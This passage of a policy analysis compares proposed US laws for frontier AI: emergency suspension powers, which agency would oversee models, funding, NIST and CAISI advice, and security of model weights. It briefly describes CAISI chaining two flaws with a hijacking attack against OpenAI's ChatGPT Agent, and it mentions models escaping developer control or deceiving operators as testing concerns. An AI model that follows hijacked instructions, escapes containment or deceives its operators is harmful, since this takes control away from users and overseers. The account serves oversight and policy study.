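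Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies close such gaps early. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar criticism, that officials can see a lot but "still only act on large events". Both are right about how the bill would probably work, although its text could be read to let the Secretary act earlier. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk could be present today even if the disaster was years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a judge might well agree.

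Trahan's summary of 19 November addresses the problem more directly with corrective orders, which officials could issue before a catastrophe was imminent. This is probably the most valuable change to the bill. Adding a filter would burden Alder far less than suspending its model, so officials should be able to order a filter on weaker evidence. Corrective orders would also make suspensions less likely, because companies would have to fix problems sooner.

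The revision would also set rules for evaluators' access to developers and for assigning evaluators. If the final text has officials make the assignments, a developer could no longer choose a lenient IVO.

### Harm from unreleased models

The FRONTIER Act handles unreleased models better than S. 5616. IVOs would assess the risks of internal use, and large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of those risks every three months. An emergency order could stop internal use or training. But the transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, so the public could learn very little about a dangerous model that stayed inside the company.

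OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. But the attack would not by itself justify an emergency order unless it showed a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. To justify one, the Secretary would have to argue that the next attack could be much worse. Under Trahan's revision, officials could presumably order better containment without predicting a catastrophe.

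According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the revision would also add audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July bill covers this important internal use only through its general rules.

### Other proposals for stopping a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department already works to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, so it is a sensible choice for stopping a model that is attacking power stations, but less so for one that can help people grow viruses. The Act would not cover models that are still in the laboratory, and it would conflict with the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both, Homeland Security couldn't use its power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless the Kill Switch Act expressly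 referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

The SAFE AI Act would combine required safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said the emergency authority would apply when there is a "serious and immediate danger". That phrase could cover smaller disasters than the FRONTIER Act, which has a threshold of 50 casualties, though the word "immediate" might make it harder to act early. The sponsors also promise due process, but how much that protects a developer would depend mostly on how soon a judge could hear its case.

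The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors, but a company could legally keep its model on the market even if its auditor found a serious danger. The accord might still help auditors gain experience before Congress requires their work, as long as companies give them enough access.

Anthropic's draft bill gives judges the largest role. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The casualty and damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

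Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after the June directive, but the rule is still a reasonable protection against officials who want to punish a company for other reasons. It needn't cause long delays, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The harder problem is that Commerce would have to persuade a judge with no technical training that an unprecedented disaster was near. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so the department could not cite a past catastrophe.

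Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further than the draft bill. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers would have to assess risks before they trained a model or used it internally, and evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access". Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. These rules would address many of the dangers that arise before release, which the draft bill's narrow emergency power would not address until very late.

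The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act quickly but keeps most disputes away from a judge for up to 45 days, while Anthropic's draft requires a judge from the start. A better rule would let the Secretary suspend a model at once, but end the suspension after about 10 days unless a judge extended it. In the invented case, Alder would have been in court by 18 March instead of 25 April, and the dangerous model would have been unavailable in the meantime.

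## Where the office sits, who runs it and what it can spend

Most of the leading bills would give the Commerce Department power over frontier models. Few of its staff know how nerve agents or nuclear weapons are made, so it isn't the obvious department to judge whether a model could teach someone to make them.

### Why most bills choose Commerce

The government's main AI testers already work in the Commerce Department, at CAISI, which is part of NIST. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also controls exports of advanced chips. Companies are used to NIST, which mostly writes voluntary technical standards, and several developers choose to give CAISI access to unreleased models. Developers might share less if the same department could ban those models.

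The main drawback of putting the office in Commerce is that the department promotes American business. A Secretary who is trying to sell American AI abroad has a reason not to announce that an American model is dangerous. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

Committee politics probably favor Commerce too. Existing committees oversee the department, and their leaders tend to protect their jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI for that reason. A bill that moved AI oversight to a new department could meet the same resistance.

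### Borrowed experts in S. 5616

Under S. 5616, the review office would borrow staff from other agencies to make up for what Commerce lacks. The bill as filed names eight agencies the office would have to work with, including the NSA, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal. Each agency would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year.

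This arrangement is sensible because borrowed staff would arrive with security clearances and know whom to call at their home agencies. But the minimum is so low that the NSA could comply by sending one person, and agencies have little reason to give up their best specialists.

The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules and set their pay freely. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while a leading AI researcher can earn many times that. The office would still struggle to match the companies' offers, but it could compete for people willing to take a pay cut.

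The President would appoint the Under Secretary in charge, with the Senate's consent. The bill requires the Under Secretary to have experience and expertise in national security but doesn't require either in AI. The staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry is missing from the list, even though the office would review chemical weapons risks. The Under Secretary could add it, but the sponsors should have included it.

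### Energy, the NSA and other hosts

The Department of Energy, which Hawley and Blumenthal chose for their testing program, knows the most about nuclear weapons. Its national laboratories design them, and their scientists already hold the clearances needed to test a model on nuclear secrets. The laboratories also have biologists and some of the world's largest supercomputers. But the department has little experience regulating software companies, and it would need the NSA's help to judge the most advanced cyberattacks.

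The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review both the hacking skills of AI models and the risk that they could help someone grow a virus. The NSA is well suited to testing for the first but not the second. Commerce would have to coordinate its regulations with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This coordination would let each agency do what it does best, as long as the NSA could borrow biologists from elsewhere.

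Developers may also hesitate to give their weights to an agency whose work includes breaking into computers. The NSA uses some software vulnerabilities for spying, so it could be tempted to keep secret the ones a model finds. Outsiders would find that hard to detect. The rules for security agencies can change quickly. In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that replaced a Biden-era directive centered on civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

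Under the June executive order, the NSA shares work on the classified cyber benchmark with the Treasury, NIST, White House officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order also directed the government's personnel office to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists, which suggests that the agencies didn't have enough of them.

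Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before ordering a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast. The department would also depend on other agencies for most of the testing.

Sanders and Casar want a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have no duty to promote business but would have to hire nearly everyone from scratch. The pause in the House bill would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, The Standard reports. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely, perhaps without meaning to, by refusing to fund the department. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, companies could keep releasing models while the office was still looking for staff.

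### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework on 7 October that would give NIST a much larger role. Democrats have since won the Senate, so she will probably chair the committee from January. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and both the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would check that developers complied.

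A committee aide told the outlet that government experts might handle testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This is a good division because outside groups don't need classified information to find out whether an agent lies. Cantwell has also said the national laboratories and experts in nuclear security and biodefense should help the government lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

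The framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement to later negotiation, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. It is a clear change for Cantwell, who earlier in 2026 cosponsored a bill under which NIST's AI center would write only voluntary standards. If NIST's standards became compulsory, companies might treat its staff less like colleagues and more like inspectors. Congress could limit that problem by having NIST write the standards and another part of Commerce enforce them.

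Cantwell may find some Republican support. Ted Cruz, the committee's current chair, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, but he also wants a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of state laws. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on his own bill in October, and Cantwell wasn't part of the negotiations.

### What $50 million means

S. 5616 authorizes $50 million for its office, but that clause would not have given the office any money. An authorization lets a program exist and usually suggests a funding level. The agency normally can't spend money until Congress also passes an appropriation, which it usually does every year. Congress often appropriates much less than it has authorized. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, and Congress appropriated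 about $9.1 billion.

The office would therefore have to compete for money every year with everything else in the department's budget. Even established agencies can't take their funding for granted. MeriTalk reports that in November 2026 Senate appropriators were seeking extra funding and protections for staffing at CISA.

The bill also doesn't specify how long the $50 million should last. Suppose an employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and secure office space. The money would pay for about 165 people for one year, or 33 people for five years, with nothing left for computing. Thirty-three people would be too few, because besides reviewing models, the office would have to design the evaluation and write both the red-teaming standards and the customer-identification rules for chip sellers and cloud companies. All of this would be due within a year of enactment, and Commerce could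 take the first 180 days to set up the office.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized more money for CAISI, $100 million a year in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At the same cost per person, that would pay for about 330 people each year. The first of those fiscal years began on 1 October 2026, but no such law has been passed.

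Both proposals are large compared with the first funding for the body that became CAISI, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). These start-up figures are only a rough guide to what a mature testing body costs, but they help explain why AISI has published so much more than CAISI.

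### The FRONTIER Act's missing office

Critics of the FRONTIER Act object that it gives a long list of duties to an office with no means of carrying them out. The text filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July mostly supports this objection. It creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of the definitions, which provides only that the Secretary of Commerce will appoint this official. The bill sets no qualifications for the job, authorizes no money and allows no special pay for technical staff.

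The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them, which is among the cheapest of the office's jobs. It also doesn't expressly let the office keep the money, and federal agencies normally have to pass such fees to the Treasury.

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks, write the licensing rules for IVOs, define which changes to a model count as substantial, and set up confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks. The regulations must go through the usual public comment process. Agencies often allow about 60 days for comments, and the White House can take up to 90 days to review an important rule. That would leave 30 days to choose an Under Secretary, hire staff, draft the rules and respond to the comments, so the office would almost certainly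 miss the deadline.

The one-year deadline for large developers' frameworks would apply even if the minimum requirements were not ready. In that case, developers would still have to cover the topics listed in the bill, but would have no set standard to meet.

The bill also gives the Under Secretary fairly narrow rulemaking power. It lists the subjects the Under Secretary may regulate instead of granting a general power to carry out the Act. The power is broadest for IVOs, where the Under Secretary can issue any other rule "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. If a gap appeared elsewhere, such as in how developers should describe an unfamiliar danger, a company could argue that only Congress could fill it.

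Still, the critics can overstate the point. Congress could appropriate money without a prior authorization, as it often does, and Commerce could hire people under its ordinary powers. The Act also leaves most of the detailed checking to IVOs, so the office could be smaller than one that tested every model itself. But it would need some excellent staff, because the Under Secretary must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before licensing the applicant. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on these decisions, which would help.

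A stranger problem comes from how Obernolte and Trahan divided their original package. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding cleared the House Science Committee on 25 June. Under a version published by the House Science Committee (2026), the Commerce Secretary would act through an existing Under Secretary to appoint the center's director within three months. If Congress passed both bills, CAISI would have the experts and the authorized money, while a different official in the same department would have the legal powers. The FRONTIER Act should at least require CAISI to support the new Under Secretary.

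The plan in Trahan's 19 November summary would partly fix the weak foundation by replacing the Under Secretary with an Office of AI Security, led by an assistant secretary whom the Senate would confirm. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, but a real office with a confirmed head is worth more than the higher title. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the funding and hiring rules may change.

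| Proposal | Body | Head | Money authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce | Under Secretary, confirmed by the Senate | $50 million, no period given |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, Commerce | Director, appointed by the Secretary | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No office defined, Commerce | Under Secretary, appointed by the Secretary | None |
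| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Office of AI Security, Commerce | Assistant secretary, confirmed by the Senate | No bill text yet |

### A Secretary who wants a model released

Suppose Alder Labs has a model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent, but the Secretary of Commerce has promised the President a successful launch before an election. Under S. 5616, the Under Secretary could decline to open a review. If the Under Secretary instead reviewed the model and refused it, Alder could appeal to the Secretary, who could reverse the decision without giving reasons. The office's annual report to Congress would have to count its reviews and their outcomes, but it wouldn't have to mention the Secretary's reversal.

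Senate confirmation would help a little. Senators could question the nominee in public, and the Secretary couldn't fire the Under Secretary without the President, because whoever appoints an official normally holds the power to remove them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably fire the Under Secretary alone, but would hardly need to. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary about emergency orders, but expressly doesn't require the Under Secretary's agreement.

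The American AI Security Act splits the work between departments, which would make interference harder because the Secretary of Commerce couldn't easily change the NSA's recommendations. However, both agencies answer to the President, and an administration that wanted to help Alder could let the review deadline pass, and Alder could then deploy.

Courts would offer little help either. Alder wouldn't sue over a decision in its favor, and a member of the public would struggle to show the concrete personal injury that federal courts require. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this through state attorneys general, who could choose to receive the IVOs' assessment reports and referrals. They could sue a developer for breaking the transparency and assessment rules, but they couldn't suspend a model. The US Attorney General could also block their case by filing a federal one over the same violations,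 and an administration friendly to the developer would have no reason to pursue that case quickly.

The best protection would be a record that the Secretary couldn't hide. Congress should require the technical staff to send their findings on any dangerous model to the relevant committees and the Secretary at the same time. If the Secretary then overruled the staff or ignored a referral from an IVO, the law should require the Secretary to explain why in writing within a few days. This wouldn't stop a determined Secretary, but most would think harder about releasing a dangerous model if they had to sign the explanation.

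### A Secretary who wants to punish a company

Suppose Alder's chief executive has criticized the President and the Secretary wants revenge. The June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models shows how quickly Commerce can disrupt a company's business. Nobody has established that the government meant to punish Anthropic, but a company in that position would struggle to prove a bad motive even if there was one.

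Officials could do a lot of damage under S. 5616 without banning a model, by repeatedly returning Alder's notice, asking for more materials and imposing daily fines for minor breaches. If they did ban the model, Alder's appeal would go to the same hostile Secretary.

The FRONTIER Act has better protections against this, though the Secretary can easily avoid one of them. Before making a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. If the Secretary has published none, there is no assessment to prepare. A provisional order doesn't need an assessment at all. Congress should require the Secretary to publish the methods in advance, so that Alder could point out that another company's model had done worse on the same test and stayed on the market.

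That comparison would be harder to make if the NSA ran the tests and classified the results, so a developer that feared unequal treatment might prefer a civilian office. The developer would also want early access to a judge. A judge can do far more to help a company the government has suspended than to protect the public from a dangerous model the government has allowed.

Honest staff would help in both cases, but S. 5616 gives them little protection. The clause that lets the office pay 50 specialists more than usual also lets the Under Secretary fire them without following civil service rules. These specialists would probably include the people who best understood the test results. Congress could easily have allowed the higher pay without making the specialists easier to fire.

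Protecting the head of the office from being fired would be much harder. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President fire the single director of a consumer finance agency only for specific kinds of misconduct. A similar rule for an AI regulator with one head would probably fail too. The White House can also influence testing informally, as the reports about CAISI's staff suggest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also leads the White House's Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A law could require officials to record any White House instruction about a particular model and send it to Congress, with a classified annex if necessary.

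## Best practices and technical assistance

Besides providing for inspections of developers, S. 5616 would have allowed, but not required, NIST to help them reduce CBRN and cyber risks. Under section 6, NIST could offer strategies, best practices, and technical assistance through the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Best practices are written advice for every developer, such as how to filter dangerous biology papers out of training data. Technical assistance is help with one company's problem, such as a safety filter that keeps failing.

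The bill would not require NIST to give advice or developers to follow it. It requires only that NIST report within a year on the status of the help it has made available, and NIST could comply by reporting that it had provided none. The $50 million the bill authorizes is for the review office, and none of it is set aside for NIST's work under section 6. NIST could also refuse to help a start-up with ten employees, which would probably need the help most.

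### Advice and orders in the same bill

The bill is much stricter about red-teaming than about the practices covered by NIST's advice, which developers could ignore without being fined. Section 5 requires the Under Secretary to issue "required standards" for red-teaming within a year, in coordination with NIST, CISA and the Energy Secretary. Section 8 requires developers to follow those standards and report on how they did so. A developer that violated them could be fined up to $1 million a day.

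The bill's list of the Under Secretary's functions calls the same standards "guidance", which is a little careless. A company that relied on that word would probably lose in court, because the sections that create the duty are clear.

The standards could cover only ways of reducing CBRN and cyber risks "during the development and training" of a model. The office could therefore require Alder Labs to remove instructions for growing dangerous viruses from its training data, or to have chemists try to get a nerve agent recipe out of an early version. It probably couldn't use the standards to make Alder watch for suspicious users after release, even though some misuse only becomes visible then. NIST could still advise Alder on monitoring, because section 6 has no such limit.

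Advice is also faster to write. Binding rules normally have to go through months of public comment, while NIST could warn developers about a new jailbreak within days. Binding standards should therefore set the result developers must achieve, and advice should cover the methods, which change quickly.

The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 relied on voluntary standards alone. The Great American AI Act draft, released in the House, would give CAISI a longer list of subjects for its voluntary standards. The subjects include prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and model extraction (copying a model's abilities by querying it many times). CAISI would also hold meetings twice a year for agencies and companies to share testing methods.

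Voluntary standards work well when companies already want the same thing, such as a common way to report test results, but less well when following them would delay a profitable release.

### How advice becomes an obligation

NIST can't punish a company for ignoring its advice, but a statute can give the advice legal force. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, does this by requiring large frontier developers to describe in their published risk frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted" best practices from national, international and industry sources.

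Suppose NIST advises developers to test models for biological risks with the safeguards removed, and most large developers start doing so. The practice is then arguably widely accepted, so Alder has to explain how its framework incorporates it. If Alder writes the test into its framework, it must carry it out, because the Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. Skipping the test could then cost Alder up to $1 million a day, even though NIST's advice is voluntary.

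The weak point is the phrase "widely-accepted", which the bill doesn't define. Alder could argue that a practice followed by three companies isn't widely accepted, or write that it had considered NIST's advice and adopted half of it. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a firmer duty to incorporate these practices, but a court would start with the bill's text. The biggest developers could also avoid an expensive practice by all refusing to adopt it, since it then couldn't become widely accepted.

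The Under Secretary could solve much of this problem by requiring developers to follow particular NIST documents, since the minimum requirements for frameworks must address best practices. But a federal regulation can normally incorporate only a specific edition of a document. The Under Secretary would have to amend the rule each time NIST updated its advice, so new advice would take effect more slowly.

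Auditors could also pressure Alder. The annual compliance auditor would check whether Alder followed any NIST practice it had written into its framework. If Alder were big enough to need an IVO, the IVO could criticize it for leaving out a practice, because the rules for IVO assessments must take best practices into account.

Courts can use NIST's advice even if Congress passes no AI law. If a criminal used Alder's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue Alder for negligence, and the court would ask whether Alder had taken reasonable care. Evidence that Alder had ignored NIST's published advice would help the hospital's case but wouldn't settle it.

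Following industry custom isn't a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most operators didn't supply radios. A court could likewise find the whole AI industry careless, but only after somebody had been harmed, and the hospital would still have to prove that better precautions would have prevented the attack.

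The government can also write NIST's advice into its contracts. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI models during federal purchasing. That agreement doesn't by itself impose conditions on developers, but an agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had followed a particular practice. A company that falsely claimed to have followed it could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. A developer could avoid the condition by not selling to the government, so this works best on companies with large federal contracts.

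### What CAISI does for developers

CAISI's advisory work is based on voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By May, CAISI had tested some advanced unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that gets a bad result decides for itself what to fix.

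One example is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in the product that July. OpenAI at first thought its other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

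No law required OpenAI to give CAISI access or make the repair, so the case is decent evidence that voluntary testing can work. But it was an easy case, because the repair was quick and OpenAI plainly didn't want criminals taking over its customers' accounts. A much harder test would be a flaw that is found just before a launch and takes two months to fix. OpenAI also chose to publish this case, and companies may be less willing to publicize flaws they didn't fix.

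CAISI and the rest of NIST also publish advice that any developer can use, including companies with no testing agreement.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse | Second public draft |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for evaluating language models | Published |
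| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published March 2026 |
| Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response | Preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models | Published 2026 |

The first of these documents, a NIST draft, is the closest to what section 6 of S. 5616 was meant to produce, because it includes example methods for reducing misuse. The monitoring document lists problems more than it gives instructions, so a developer could not yet follow it step by step and an auditor would have little to check. NIST (2026) based it on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for further guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

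Developers can also learn from CAISI's tests. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop reported that the models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. A developer with this problem needs to change when its model refuses, because the model can already recognize the risk.

The center is struggling. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The head of NIST now also runs the center, which has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center released the document on incidents under that name, so at least some general advice still reaches the public, although the center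 no longer publishes its model evaluations.

CAISI's role under the June 2026 order is unclear. The text in the Federal Register does not mention the center. Other agencies must consult several officials, including NIST's director, while the head of the NSA decides which models the order covers.

The White House announced on 3 August that the order's voluntary testing framework was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but withholding the rest means that developers outside the scheme can't learn from its practices and auditors can't check companies against them.

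### Help for hospitals, banks and volunteer programmers

People have to repair the software vulnerabilities that models like Mythos find. The June order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 30 days to form a clearinghouse for this work. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part.

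Suppose three companies use AI to scan the same program, which many hospitals run. They find the same 40 flaws, so the program's two maintainers receive 120 reports, some of them probably wrong. A clearinghouse could have one company do the scan, check which flaws are real and rank them by danger. It could then help the hospitals get the repairs. This would save work and give attackers less time to exploit the flaws.

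The clearinghouse would also hold a list of serious unrepaired flaws, which would be extremely valuable to a thief, so security and staffing matter more than usual. The order provides no new money for the job, and the federal technology hiring program it relies on had brought in only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Treasury works with banks on cybersecurity, but it is a strange choice to coordinate repairs for hospitals and power companies.

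The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These organizations often have few security specialists, so they may need people to fix flaws as much as they need better tools to find them.

The Great American AI Act draft would help open-source maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after software that anyone can use. CISA would have to award grants to US-based developers of critical open-source packages for repairs, security evaluations and regular maintenance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would have to give those developers access to advanced models that can find and fix vulnerabilities, which is fair given that AI-powered bug reports have flooded open-source projects. Maintainers could choose whether to accept the help.

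Limiting the program to US-based developers is harder to defend, because American hospitals also run software maintained in Germany or Japan, and a flaw in it is just as dangerous to them. Companies would also need to check who was asking for access. In 2024 a programmer discovered that someone had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a small open-source project, and had then planted a back door in its code. Someone could use the same approach to get a powerful hacking model through the program.

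### Advising and policing

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it" when describing the government's plans for checking AI models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Developers have good reason to care about that promise. An engineer who tells a government tester that a safety filter fails in Korean saves the tester days of work. If the tester could also fine the company, its lawyers would want to approve that message first and might well delete it.

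S. 5616 did little to keep developers' conversations with NIST confidential. NIST would have advised developers, but it would also have had to work with the review office and lend it staff. The bill called for procedures to protect sensitive information in the reports developers had to file. It had no rule to keep what a developer told NIST in confidence from the officials reviewing its model. A developer that asked NIST for help with a weak filter could later have found the same weakness cited in a prohibition.

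One objection to voluntary testing is that a company's candor is of limited use if the company can withdraw it. A developer can leave its agreement with CAISI or never sign one, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects a bad result. Compulsory access would at least guarantee that testers got the model.

Required access wouldn't guarantee that AI testers knew where to look. A company can hand over its weights and every document the law requires without mentioning what its engineers are worried about. Bank examiners face a similar problem, yet they learn a great deal even though their agencies can fine banks. But they have detailed accounting records and long experience of how banks fail, while AI testers are still working out what to check.

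Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports and has no power to punish pilots. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, many about problems an inspector would never have seen.

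The need for candor is therefore a good reason to separate the adviser from the enforcer, but a poor reason to leave access voluntary. Congress could require developers to provide their models for testing while keeping CAISI's conversations with them confidential. For example, a developer that reported a flaw and fixed it within 30 days could avoid a fine. CAISI would still have to immediately tell enforcement officials about any sign of an imminent catastrophic risk. But confidentiality would sometimes keep those officials from learning about a lesser danger that CAISI had found, which would be very hard to defend if the danger later caused a disaster.

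If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the separate CAISI bill, it would roughly create this division without intending to. CAISI could share its methods and general expertise with the new Under Secretary, but not what a particular company had told it. CAISI shouldn't share that information with the White House either. Although CAISI can't fine anyone today, a company that had quarreled with the President might still withhold information if it thought its admissions would reach his staff.

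## Cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties

S. 5616 would have made advice from NIST optional, but its next two sections would have required developers to protect their models from theft. Bills on AI security also aim to keep models from attacking other people's computers and to ensure that the government learns when either kind of protection fails. A developer can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. For example, a model can break into other people's servers even if its own weights are secure.

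S. 5616 deals almost entirely with theft. The FRONTIER Act has looser rules on theft but also requires incident reports. Neither has an express rule on containment (keeping a model inside the computers where its developer is running it).

### Who would write the security standard

Under section 7 of S. 5616, the director of CISA would "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards to protect model weights and other sensitive information. CISA would have to coordinate with the NSA, NIST and the head of the review office. Section 8 would require developers to implement the standards and report on how they did so, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The office could set up ways to verify those reports but would not have to.

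The phrase "or identify" would let CISA adopt an existing document, and the bill specifically allows it to draw on joint cybersecurity bulletins. The NSA, CISA and several allied governments had published one in April 2024. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises organizations to isolate the storage that holds their model weights and to harden every interface that can reach it. CISA could therefore have had a basic standard ready within weeks.

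Section 7 gives CISA no deadline for writing the security standards, so it could legally take five years, while the review office would have one year to write its red-teaming standards. Developers would have no security standards to implement until CISA finished. The Secretary of Commerce couldn't order CISA to hurry, because CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

Section 7 also doesn't name any specific control, such as encryption, that the standards must include. This omission is easier to defend, since any list in a statute would soon be out of date. Congress could instead have specified the kind of attacker that developers must be able to resist. As written, a standard that stops only unskilled attackers would satisfy section 7, even if it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

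The bill's coverage is poorly suited to preventing theft. It covers only models that US users can access, which might exclude a developer's unreleased model, probably the one a thief wants most. It also covers open-weight models, with no exception for weights the developer has already published. CISA would presumably not have applied the security duties to published weights, but the FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

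### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, offers the best-known way to specify the attacker. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five security levels, each of which would probably defeat one class of attacker. The attacker budgets below are RAND's rough upper limits for one operation, and the controls are a simplified selection.

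| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget and time | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hackers | $1,000, several days | Software updates, strong passwords, login codes |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000, several weeks | Encrypted storage, monitored company laptops, outside security tests |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | $1 million, several months | Few copies of the weights, a short access list, checks on insiders |
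| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | $10 million, a year | Strong isolation, hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use |
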